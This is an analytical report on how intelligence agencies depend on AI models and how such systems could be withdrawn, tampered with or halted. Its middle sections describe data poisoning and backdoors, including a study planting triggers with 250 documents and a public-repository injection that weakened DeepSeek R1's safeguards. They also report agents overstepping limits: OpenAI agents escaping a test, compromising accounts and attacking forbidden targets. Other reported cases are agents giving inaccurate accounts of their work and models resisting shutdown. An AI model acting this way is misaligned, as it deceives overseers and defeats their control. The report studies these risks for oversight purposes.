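An "any lawful use" term removes the supplier's usage policy but leaves the supplier free to end the contract. Some officials want to prevent that. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages purchasing for much of the federal government, had drafted terms for civilian contracts requiring AI companies to grant an irrevocable licence to use their systems for any lawful purpose.

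If the missile analysts need 30 weeks to replace their model and the supplier gives 30 days' notice, an irrevocable licence would let them keep using the model while they prepare the new one. It would also stop the supplier from threatening to withdraw the model to get better terms from the agency at renewal.

The licence is most useful where the agency already has a copy of the model on its own network. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the licence gives the agency a legal claim but can't keep the service working if somebody switches it off. The right to use one version doesn't include the next version or the engineers who keep the tools running, unless the contract lists them. The licence also binds only the supplier, so an irrevocable licence from Anthropic would not have stopped the Commerce Department from issuing its order in June.

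Such terms may also reduce the choice of suppliers. A company that objects to unlimited use may stay out of government work, and one that accepts may charge more because it gives up the power to leave. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. But if the most cautious developers leave, an agency loses the people most likely to warn it that a model isn't ready for a task.

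### Countries that rent a foreign model

The June order showed what can happen to America's allies when another government controls the model they use. TechSpot reports that it cut off Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand without warning. These countries are the closest intelligence partners of the United States and the other members of the Five Eyes alliance. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was evaluating, so Britain lost the use of the models and, for a time, its means of judging their risks. When the NSA's computers failed in 2000, its British counterpart could take over some of the work because its systems were separate. In June 2026, by contrast, parts of the NSA and the British testers lost the same model within about a week of each other.

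About ten days after the order, both models were still offline for most users. The missile analysts in the earlier example could manage for a week without their system. An allied agency with the same limit and no fallback would have exceeded it. Without knowing that the interruption would be temporary, the agency would have had to decide whether to start an expensive move to another model or wait for Washington to reverse the order.

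Moving to another American supplier would not help, because Washington can send the same letter to all of them. Storing the data outside the United States doesn't solve the problem either. Unit 8200's archive was in the Netherlands, and an American company could still disable the services the unit used there. TechSpot describes European concern that the United States could one day restrict Azure, Amazon's cloud or Google's in the same way.

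An ally is safer with a copy of the model on its own classified network, since an order to the supplier can't disable that copy. Such an order can still block new versions and forbid the supplier's engineers to help. The June order covered foreign nationals anywhere, so it would also have applied to a British officer on secondment to an American agency. Some members of a joint team could therefore lose access to a shared tool while others kept it.

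Suppliers are also getting better at telling customers apart. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. Anthropic's identity verification policy, due to start on 8 July, would let it confirm which users are US citizens. The June order forced the company to cut off Americans along with everyone else, so American customers had their own reasons to want it lifted. With reliable checks, a future order could affect only foreigners, and an ally might wait longer to regain access. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, said that every country would now be asking what it needs "to achieve sovereignty".

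## When the system itself cannot be trusted

An agency notices when a supplier or a government withdraws its model, but it may not notice if the model keeps running for purposes the agency did not choose. Somebody may have tampered with the model before the agency installed it, or a few leaders may use it to get around officials who would have refused an order. The model may also act in ways that nobody authorised.

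### Backdoors and secret loyalties

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger occurs, such as a particular phrase. Suppose the missile analysts' model has a backdoor that makes it leave out of its summaries any passage naming a certain construction firm. It handles everything else normally, so it passes its tests. The analysts read a summary that doesn't mention the firm and conclude that nobody on the calls mentioned it.

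*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) compares backdoors with other kinds of tampering. An attacker can make a model worse overall, but performance tests would show that. An attacker can also give it a constant political slant, which testers can find by repeatedly asking it about politics. A backdoor is harder to find because it stays inactive until its trigger appears.

A *secret loyalty* would be even harder to detect. A model with one would work for the attacker in many different situations, without needing a trigger, and hide that it was doing so. Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models are not capable enough to do this, but that models may be in the near future.

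Foreign states are thought to be the most likely attackers because they have the money, the skilled hackers and the motive. An outsider can publish poisoned text on the web and hope that a developer collects it for training, but can't be sure that it will get past the developer's filters. An employee of the developer can reach the private data used in the later stages of training. Senior executives are a particular concern because they can often override security controls. An intelligence agency could end up with a model that consistently underestimates an adversary's forces, or with briefings that lean towards the adversary's interests.

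### How few poisoned documents it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of a model's training text to poison it. If so, large models would be hard to poison, because they learn from so much text. The team included staff from Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute.

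The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger models generally received more text. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise. They measured how unpredictable the text became after the trigger and counted a rise of 50 on their scale as a successful attack.

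The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If success had depended on that percentage, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 for the largest.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they further trained finished models. They planted a backdoor in Meta's Llama 3.1 that made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and a hundredfold increase in clean examples made little difference.

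These results don't show that somebody could plant a useful backdoor in an agency's model. Banerjee and Aarne read them as suggesting that a few documents can poison a model of any size, but the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and the most advanced models are probably much larger. Leaving one firm out of a summary is also a subtler behaviour than producing gibberish, and may take more examples to teach. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that developers normally add afterwards. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

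Banerjee and Aarne also cite a case from outside the laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, which allowed users to get past the model's safeguards. One person working alone had influenced a major model, although weakening a safeguard is very different from making a model deceive its owner.

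### Finding a tampered model and cleaning up after it

An agency's usual checks would probably miss a backdoor. Accreditation doesn't test the model's answers. A digital fingerprint of the model's file can prove that nobody swapped the file on its way to the network, but if the tampering happened during training, the fingerprint will still match. Screening the training data can fail too. Banerjee and Aarne describe an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which a model acting as a judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even though the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked.

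Testing the model before use reveals a backdoor only if the testers happen to include its trigger. Suppose the trigger turns up by chance in one request in 100,000. An agency that tests 2,000 typical requests has about a 2% chance of including it. If staff then send 300,000 requests a day, the backdoor will act on about three of them.

A classified network keeps the attacker away from the installed model, but the attacker may not need access. Intelligence agencies give their models text written by the people they are watching. A state that knew the trigger could put it in messages it expected the agency to intercept.

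Relying on one model makes it a more valuable target, because an attacker who tampers with it reaches every office at once. This reliance also makes the damage harder to repair. Banerjee and Aarne imagine that in 2028 Chinese operatives poison a coding model that most American technology companies use. The developer finds out nine months after the model's release, and companies have to rewrite years of software because they can't tell which parts are safe.

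An intelligence agency would have the same problem with its reports. If the missile analysts found the backdoor after nine months, they would have to recheck every summary the model had written, and they couldn't use that model to do it. A second model could do much of the rechecking, unless it had been trained on the same poisoned pages. Developers collect much of their text from the same public web, so two models could share a planted flaw just as they share ordinary errors.

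### Officials who can refuse an order

Tampering deceives the people in charge of an agency, but those people may also misuse the system themselves. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize power because the group would need far less help. Until now, a leader who wanted to break the law has needed soldiers to obey, officials to process the paperwork and analysts to find opponents. Any of them may refuse, delay or warn somebody, and the leader has to consider that before giving an order. If AI systems can do the same work and will obey, the leader needs only the people who control the systems.

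Davidson and his co-authors worry most about AI that is openly loyal to the head of an institution, AI with secret loyalties, and a small group having sole access to the most capable systems. Their argument mainly concerns AI much more capable than today's.

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) describes a version of this problem that doesn't involve a coup. American officials have reasons to refuse an unlawful order. The law protects their jobs if they refuse, a later administration may prosecute them if they don't, and they have moral commitments of their own. An AI system has none of these reasons unless its developers build in a substitute or the law requires one. Officials have also exposed abuses afterwards, including the torture at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, whereas an AI system on a secret network would normally keep such abuses secret.

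Suppose an agency's director orders staff to search intercepted calls for material on a domestic political rival, and each person involved has an independent one in 1,000 chance of refusing or reporting the order. The chance that at least one person does so is 86% with 2,000 people and 2% with 20. Those are the team sizes in the comparison of targeting work before and after Maven, although nobody has suggested that Maven's users received such an order. The real drop would probably be smaller, because most people in a large secret operation see too little of it to know that they should object.

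Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, uses law professor Ashley Deeks's term "double black box" to explain why outsiders may not notice such an abuse either. Nobody can fully explain how the model reached its answer, and secrecy rules keep Congress, the courts and the public from seeing the work.

Relying on one system would make misuse easier to organise. If every office uses the same platform, a change to the instructions the platform sends with each request can alter every office's work at once. Several models trained to refuse different requests would be harder to redirect, but this protection disappears if the government requires every supplier to remove its model's refusals.

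O'Keefe and colleagues concede that AI has not yet fundamentally changed how the executive branch works. They also accept that it could make government more efficient and more responsive to elected leaders, and that people reasonably disagree about how far officials should be able to slow a president down. Unelected officials can obstruct a lawful policy as easily as an unlawful one. This is a good reason to want a more obedient civil service, but only where the orders are lawful, and a system that obeys every order would carry out unlawful ones too.

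The argument may also give human officials too much credit. Neither the law nor their consciences stopped the people who committed the abuses at Abu Ghraib. In that case, people in the organisation helped mainly by exposing the abuses. A well-designed AI system might expose abuses better than frightened staff, because it could keep complete records. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether such systems could report abuses to Congress automatically. That would help only if the people giving the orders could not switch the reporting off.

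Developers could instead train models to refuse unlawful orders. Rozenshtein, who used to work on national security at the Justice Department, supports exploring this but points out that nobody has worked out how to teach a model what following the law means. Lawyers often disagree about surveillance law, and a model that refused a lawful request in a crisis could do serious harm. Whoever decided what the model refuses would also gain some control over the agency, which is what the Pentagon accused Anthropic of seeking.

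In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, the US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) expects information flowing up to a single model that advises the president to bring a larger change than the model Rozenshtein imagines, which carries the president's preferences down to every office. A model advising the president could bring him or her raw intercepts without an analyst explaining why one of them was doubtful.

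DiNapoli proposes dividing such a system into separate agents, each with its own data, so that one agent's invented facts don't reach the others. This should limit the spread of many mistakes, but it would protect less against a backdoor if all the agents ran on the same model.

### Agents that exceed their permission

An agent can search files, run programs and use other services with little supervision, so it can do things that nobody asked for. In 2026, agents that AI laboratories were training or testing reached real systems without permission. OpenAI's agents left a cybersecurity test, compromised outside accounts and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that more than 1,000 agents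 were involved and also mentions improper contact with American and Australian government websites.

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that should have been working offline reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the company's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and some other work with its most capable models. No intelligence operation depended on that training run, and an agency would have more reason to hesitate before halting an agent it was using in the middle of an operation.

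Eight days later, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model it had planned to release in October. In tests, the model would sometimes continue a task without asking permission or give an inaccurate account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

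Jain described a trade-off. The model had become better at finishing difficult tasks, and OpenAI wants its agents to push through obstacles, but an agent can treat a limit on its actions as another obstacle. An agency that asks for a more persistent agent may therefore get one that respects limits less.

The inaccurate accounts would be especially harmful in intelligence work. Suppose an analyst asks an agent to search all 600 hours of calls about the missile site for the name of a supplier. If it searches only 300 hours, doesn't find the name, and reports that it searched all 600, she will think the supplier never came up.

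Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar problem in the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release. Eastern Eye reports that the model carried out an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It sometimes continued after being explicitly told that the target was off limits. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, and the model may have recognised that it was in a simulation, so these figures don't predict how often this would happen in an agency. But they show that a newer model can be worse at keeping to its limits. Some models have also resisted shutdown in laboratory experiments.

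The greater danger for an agency may come from a system it installed for good reasons. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, describe an approved agent that gradually exceeds its intended limits. They think this is a nearer risk than an agent escaping and acquiring resources for itself, because models already have the abilities it requires. As the agent proves useful, staff check its work less carefully and let it make decisions they never meant to hand over.

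The missile analysts might first let an agent sort calls, then search other offices' files, and finally request new satellite images. Each step would save time, but eventually the agent would be choosing what the agency looks at without anyone having decided that it should. If the agency relied on this one system, the agent could also reach more data than a single-task tool could, and managers would be slower to switch it off.

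Agencies have some protection that OpenAI's tests lacked. A classified network keeps an agent off the public internet, and administrators can block it from files instead of trusting it to stay out. But agencies still have to keep secrets separate within the network. An agent that opened a file its user wasn't cleared to see would cause a security breach, even if it did so only to finish its task.

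### What the lack of public cases means

There is no public case of an intelligence agency's deployed model acting on a backdoor, replacing officials who would have refused an unlawful order, or exceeding its authority. The false report about a Chinese ship, according to CNN, came from a chatbot's mistake and an analyst who trusted it. In June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues wrote that nobody had confirmed a real-world case of AI escaping human control, although researchers had collected hundreds of user reports of deceptive or otherwise worrying behaviour. The incidents at OpenAI involved the company's own agents in training and testing.

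This is only partly reassuring, because such a case is unlikely to become public. An agency would have to notice the problem, trace it to the model and tell somebody outside. The NSA's network failure in 2000 became public within a week, despite the director's order to keep it secret, but thousands of employees had seen their computers stop. If a backdoor removed one firm's name from a summary, nobody might notice.

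Suppose somebody initially thinks there is a 10% chance that an agency's model has been doing one of these things. If such a case had a 90% chance of becoming public, hearing nothing should lower their estimate to about 1%. If secrecy cut the chance of it becoming public to 20%, hearing nothing should lower their estimate only to about 8%.

The estimate still falls in both cases. Secrecy makes the lack of reports less informative, but doesn't make it evidence of a cover-up.

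The most useful evidence would be in the agency's own records, such as logs of what its AI agents opened and what its models left out. Bollinger and colleagues note that outsiders cannot see many of the most revealing traces. An inspector with a security clearance could examine them, but would need the technical skill to recognise a problem and enough independence to report it.

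## Who can order a halt, and how earlier halts went

In the United States, an agency's leaders, the president, Congress or a court can order the agency to stop using an AI model. They act on different grounds, and differ in how much they know about a secret system and how quickly they can stop it. An inspector who finds a fault in the model can report it, but usually cannot switch the model off.

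### Who can stop a system

Agency leaders can order a halt fastest. The official who accepted the risk of running a system can withdraw its authority to operate, and the head of the agency can stop it on cost alone. At the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), whose AI rules also cover its intelligence offices, designated officials can require staff to retire any use of AI that breaks the rules, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*.

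Under a revision that took effect in September 2026, the department's chief AI officer, who can stop a forbidden use, can also waive those rules, including the outright bans. The officer must consult colleagues, record the reasons and stay within the law and government-wide policy. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that a waiver needs no independent review and has no expiry date.

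According to HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems*, the NSA's director can issue directives in a security emergency that bind every agency with national security systems, the networks that carry intelligence, military command and similar work. Because this is a cybersecurity power, it would be better suited to halting a model with a backdoor than one that translates badly. A president can overrule all these officials and can withdraw an authority he granted, as George W. Bush did in 2004. In Britain, a minister issues the warrants that allow intelligence agencies to collect data in bulk, and a judicial commissioner has to approve them. Either can end a programme by refusing to renew its warrant.

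Congress can forbid spending on a programme that the agency wants to keep. It can also protect an existing system unintentionally. When it has not passed a full-year budget, it usually extends the previous year's funding temporarily. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), the extension in force until 11 December 2026 bars the Pentagon from starting new programmes. A replacement that counts as a new programme therefore has to wait, while the system already in the budget keeps its funding. Democrats won both chambers in November and will run the committees from January. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, has named contracts with private companies as a subject for oversight.

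Courts can rule a programme unlawful only if somebody brings a case, and people rarely know that a secret system has affected them. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance because the plaintiffs could not show that the agency was likely to intercept their messages. Suppliers can bring a case more easily because they know what the government has done to them. Even if a court rules a programme unlawful, the programme may not stop at once. In May 2015 a federal appeals court found that the NSA's collection of phone records went beyond what the law allowed, but let it continue while Congress debated a replacement.

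Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) can examine documents and publish findings, but they can't order an agency to stop. The same is true of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body that reviews counterterrorism programmes. Some countries give their overseers more power. In 2022 the Dutch oversight committee ordered the country's two intelligence services to delete five large datasets they had kept too long.

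### The 2024 framework for national security AI

*National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) required national security agencies to follow common rules on AI, which the White House published the same month in its *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). The rules applied to particular uses of AI rather than to whole models, so an agency might have to stop using a language model for one task while keeping it for another.

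Agencies were not allowed to track people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights, infer a person's religion from biometric data alone, or remove humans from the decisions that lead to the use of nuclear weapons. They could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only after rigorous testing and with trained staff overseeing the work. An intelligence report based solely on AI output had to carry a warning to its readers. The report that the CIA generated with AI would have needed one if, as Semafor reported, no human took part.

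The framework also set minimum practices for "high-impact" uses, where an AI output was a principal basis for a decision that could seriously affect security, rights or safety. Labelling someone a suspected terrorist was one example. The agency had to:

- assess the expected benefits and risks, and show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives
- test the system under realistic conditions
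- obtain an evaluation from somebody outside the development team, where practicable
- train the operators and guard against automation bias
- keep monitoring the system and review it periodically.

The framework barred an agency from using a system if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, or if tests did not confirm that the system worked as intended. Both rules were mainly barriers to adopting a system. Once a system was running, staff had to reduce new risks "as appropriate", but the framework set no level of failure at which they had to stop using it.

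An agency's chief AI officer could waive a minimum practice, though not a ban, for up to a year at a time. One permitted reason was that following the practice would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An agency that depends on a system can make that case more easily than one with a fallback. Suppose a proper test would take the missile analysts' system out of service for three weeks, and they can manage without it for only one week. Their agency would have grounds for a waiver, while an agency with a second system would have to do the test.

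Just Security pointed out that Biden's memorandum did not require agencies to report anything to Congress. The framework partly made up for this by requiring privacy officers to list every waiver in annual reports that by law go to Congress. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies also had to publish the number of waivers each year, but not what each one allowed.

### Where the rules stand now

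The framework is no longer in force. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". That guidance includes the framework, though the text does not name it. Officials had until 3 September to issue a replacement policy, but there is no public confirmation that they did. Trump also ordered a classified annex, so outsiders may never see all of the new rules.

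The White House memorandum deals more with preventing outsiders from halting AI systems than with ordering halts. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that missions depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The government must also keep a system "controllable", meaning that staff can monitor it and take corrective action.

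Trump also told agencies to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against this policy, including their work as subcontractors. An agency head may grant an exception of up to a year for mission-critical work, and must report it to two presidential advisers within 30 days. Under both presidents, an agency could postpone compliance by showing that it could not manage without the system. Neither president required the agency to use the extra year to prepare a fallback.

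Observers disagree about whether Trump's national security memorandum on AI makes policy more or less cautious. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum's references to civil liberties are lip service. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more careful approach than before. They are comparing the memorandum with different earlier policies. It covers oversight more fully than Trump's earlier orders to remove restrictions on AI, but it has no list of banned uses as detailed as its predecessor's.

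### Rules on switching a system off

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020. One of them, "governable", requires engineers to design systems so that people can detect unintended behaviour and "disengage or deactivate" a deployed system that behaves this way. A system can formally satisfy this principle and still be hard to stop if the agency using it can't do without it.

The Pentagon has a more detailed policy for weapons, Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version requires that people be able to intervene if a weapon starts to operate in unintended ways, according to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in a database of AI policies. Trump's memorandum ordered an update by early September, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* places that update at the centre of the argument over military AI. Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous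 Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes continuing disagreement about what counts as an autonomous weapon. A model that summarises intercepts or suggests targets to an officer is not a weapon under the directive, so only the broader principle applies to most intelligence work.

People can deactivate a misbehaving system only if someone monitors it. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey, published on 14 October, of officials responsible for ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, although a 2021 Pentagon memo encourages it. Four said their project's requirements did not match the memo's principles. The office that helps staff follow those principles had filled three of its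 ten posts. Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage. Not knowing is still a poor sign, because a monitoring plan should exist before a system goes into use.

European law mostly leaves national governments to decide whether a British or French agency must halt an AI system. The EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to stop it, but exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An agency that uses the same model for ordinary civilian work can't claim the exemption for that work. The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its own AI convention for signature in 2024. The convention excludes national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities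 must still comply with international law.

### The internet records programme, 2004 and 2011

After the September 2001 attacks, President Bush authorised the NSA to collect internet metadata in bulk. Metadata shows who emailed whom and when, but not what they wrote. Under the NSA's legal theory, it "acquired" a message only when an analyst selected it, not when its computers collected it, according to the Star-Advertiser's *NSA report says internet 'metadata' logs were focus of visit to Ashcroft*.

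Until May 2003 a single lawyer, John Yoo, advised the attorney general and the White House on the programme, according to the inspectors general's *Unclassified Report On The President's Surveillance Program*. After he left, new lawyers at the Justice Department concluded that the law did not support parts of the programme. In March 2004 James Comey, the acting attorney general, refused to sign its renewal.

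Bush at first continued without the department's approval, but on 19 March he withdrew the NSA's authority to collect internet metadata. He gave the agency one week to stop and to block access to what it already held, according to EFF's summary of a leaked report by the NSA's inspector general. The NSA stopped on 26 March. emptywheel's *The 2009 Draft NSA IG Report* (2013) quotes a passage showing that officials immediately began looking for another legal basis. On 14 July the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves surveillance in secret, signed an order for the same data, and collection resumed. Analysts had gone 110 days without new records. Public documents do not show which investigations suffered.

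The NSA ended the programme for good in 2011, this time by its own choice. Its director had asked for a review of the programme's value, according to *Newly Declassified Documents Regarding the Now Discontinued NSA Bulk Electronic Communications*, an official release. When the programme became public in 2013, a government spokesman said it had stopped for "operational and resource reasons", according to *NSA Claims That It Has Stopped Collecting Bulk Domestic Email Records* (Mother Jones, 2013).

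This left out that the NSA could still analyse Americans' email links with less supervision by the court, as Savage (2015) revealed in the New York Times article *File Says N.S.A. Found Way to Replace Email Program*. By December 2011 the agency had destroyed the old records, but other systems could meet some of the same needs, according to The Hill's *Docs*. Emptywheel's *An Unclassified Statement about Where NSA's Internet Dragnet Went* quotes a court declaration in which an NSA official had confirmed that the agency could collect some metadata under the rules for surveillance abroad and a separate law on foreign targets. The Washington Times (2015) reported that Timothy Edgar, a former White House privacy official, told the New York Times that foreign collection gave the NSA all the internet metadata it needed.

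The existence of a substitute may not fully explain why the NSA shut down its bulk email program in 2011. The inspector general gave three other reasons, which the government blacked out, according to SC Magazine's *NSA shuttered bulk email program in 2011, replaced with similar initiatives*.

### Total Information Awareness, 2003

Congress used its control of funding to stop Total Information Awareness, a research programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. John Poindexter, the former national security adviser who led the programme, wanted to search travel, financial and other records for patterns that might reveal a terrorist plot. Press reports in November 2002 caused a public outcry, because most of the people in such records would be innocent.

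In February 2003 Congress restricted funding for the programme until the Pentagon explained it. The Pentagon sent a report in May and renamed the programme Terrorism Information Awareness. In September, about ten months after the programme was first reported, Congress ended the funding and closed Poindexter's office. Few analysts lost a tool they used every day, because most of the work was still research.

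Congress left an exception for some tools used in foreign intelligence and put the details in a classified annex to the bill. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in National Journal that parts of the programme had moved, under new names, to a research office based at the NSA. The public debate had ended when the programme's original office closed, and most members of Congress could not openly discuss what had survived.

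### The phone records programme, 2015 and 2019

The NSA also collected bulk records of Americans' phone calls, listing the numbers, time and length of each call. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, exposed the programme in June 2013. The Oversight Board reported in January 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation.

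In June 2015 Congress banned the NSA's bulk collection of phone records and gave the agency 180 days to change over. From late November the phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court order to obtain records connected to a particular suspect. The agency had to destroy five years of stored data, but technical staff could use it for three more months to check that the new system was producing the right records, according to Common Dreams' *New Docs Reveal NSA Never Ended Bulk Email Collection* (2015). This is the only halt in this group with a planned overlap between the old system and its successor.

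In 2018 the NSA announced that some phone companies had sent it records under the new system that it had no right to receive. It couldn't separate them from the lawful ones, so it deleted all the call records it had obtained under that system, hundreds of millions in total. It suspended the programme in early 2019, and the legal authority lapsed in March 2020. Investigators could still obtain an individual's phone records with ordinary legal orders, but no publicly known programme replaced the NSA's.

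The Oversight Board reported in February 2020 that the programme had cost about $100 million from 2015 to 2019 and contributed to 15 intelligence reports. Only two gave the FBI information it did not already have. After one, the FBI looked into a person and took no further action. The other led it to open an investigation. Even so, the Trump administration had asked Congress in 2019 to make the authority permanent, in case the programme became useful again.

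### The removal of Kaspersky software, 2017

Kaspersky Lab is a Russian company whose antivirus software, like CrowdStrike's, has deep access to the computers it protects. On 13 September 2017 DHS ordered civilian agencies to find the company's products within 30 days, plan their removal within 60 and start removing them after 90. DHS feared that the Russian government could exploit the software to spy on American networks, with or without the company's help.

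Kaspersky denied helping any government spy, and DHS published no proof that it had. Congress also passed its own ban, and a federal appeals court rejected the company's challenge in 2018. The court held that Congress was protecting government networks, not punishing the company.

About 15% of the agencies that reported back had found traces of Kaspersky's software. They lost little by removing it, because other companies sold products that did the same job. Finding every copy was harder, since some manufacturers had built Kaspersky's code into their own products. An agency told to remove a language model could also have difficulty finding every tool that runs on it.

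### Comparing the halts

| Halt | Who ordered it, and why | Time allowed or taken | What took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total Information Awareness, 2003 | Congress, over privacy | About 10 months from the first press reports | Parts continued under other names |
| Internet records, 2004 | The president, after legal objections | 1 week | The same collection under a court order, 110 days later |
| Internet records, 2011 | The NSA, after a review of their value | Not public | Other legal powers, mainly aimed at foreign communications |
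| Phone records, 2015 | Congress, over privacy and legality | 180 days | Records held by the phone companies |
| Kaspersky, 2017 | DHS, over possible Russian access | 90 days until removal began | Other companies' software |
| Phone records, 2019 | The NSA, over cost, errors and low value | Not public | Nothing comparable is known |

Officials often predicted that a halt would cause serious harm. Comey wrote in his 2018 memoir that in 2004 Vice President Dick Cheney told him thousands of people would die if the Justice Department withdrew its support for the surveillance programme. In 2003 the White House argued that Congress was about to give up a potentially important tool against terrorism. In 2013 the NSA credited its phone and internet surveillance with helping to disrupt 54 terrorist plots or other activities. Under questioning in the Senate, its leaders conceded that the phone records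 alone had been decisive in one case, or perhaps two. Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, members of the intelligence committee, said officials had also significantly exaggerated the value of the email records.

No public evidence links an attack to any of these halts, but this supports halting less than it seems to, partly because attacks are rare. If a programme prevented one attack every two years on average, a 110-day gap would have only about a one in seven chance of letting one through. In several cases the work continued elsewhere, so nobody could observe what would have happened without it. If an attack did occur, investigators might never learn that a missing record would have revealed it.

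The Oversight Board's count is better evidence, because it measures what the phone programme contributed while it was running. It shows that the officials who defended the programme overestimated its value, at least in its later form, but not that every such warning is wrong. The NSA and its critics could have known the programme's value much earlier if somebody had kept such a count since 2001.

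The reason for a halt determines whether it matters that the work moved elsewhere. The government objected to Kaspersky as a supplier, not to antivirus protection, so it wanted agencies to replace the software. Members of Congress who thought it was wrong to mine innocent people's records had much less reason to be satisfied when parts of Total Information Awareness reappeared at the NSA. In the 2004 halt, the Justice Department's lawyers objected to the legal basis, so a court order for the same data answered their objection, but not the objections of people who opposed the collection itself.

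### What differs with a general-purpose model

Each of these programmes and products did a fairly narrow job, but an agency may use one language model to translate calls, search files, draft reports and write software. If a court found that analysts had used the model to search Americans' messages unlawfully, it could order them to stop those searches without stopping the translations. An order against the supplier, as in the Kaspersky case, would end both the searches and the translations.

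An order banning only some uses of an AI system would do less damage than a full halt but would be harder to enforce. When the NSA stopped collecting internet records in 2011, its engineers could check whether any were still arriving. With an AI system, an analyst can type a forbidden question into the same box as a permitted one, and only someone who reads the logs will find out. The forbidden work is also easier to move than it was in 2011, because any other capable model on the network may be able to do it without a new collection system.

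Deleting the results would also be harder. The NSA could destroy its phone records because it stored them as records, but a model's text stays in an agency's files, often with no label. If the agency later found that some of this text was unlawful or wrong, it might be unable to separate the good from the bad, as the NSA was with its phone records in 2018. The NSA could delete all of its records, but the agency might not have that option.

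The Oversight Board could measure the value of a phone record by asking whether the FBI had learned something new from it. That method would not work well for an AI model either. A model that translates a call adds no new source, but it may get the translation to an analyst days sooner. To estimate the effect of halting the model, an agency would have to measure delays and errors with and without it, ideally by switching it off for a few days while a fallback was ready.

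The biggest difference may be the time needed to recover. In 2004 the NSA mainly needed a new legal basis, since the court ordered the same kind of collection the agency had been doing until March, and collection resumed after 110 days. The missile analysts need about 210 days to replace their system, mostly for contracts, accreditation and testing. With the week's notice that Bush gave the NSA, they would have no system for about 203 days. A court order would shorten that only if it let them switch the old system back on.

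## The removal of Claude from the Pentagon in 2026

On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using Claude, far longer than the week the NSA had in 2004. It took just over seven months, and during that time its staff kept using the model in a war with Iran. Anthropic sued in two courts, and the lawsuits made public many of the emails, orders and declarations behind the decision.

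### The failed talks

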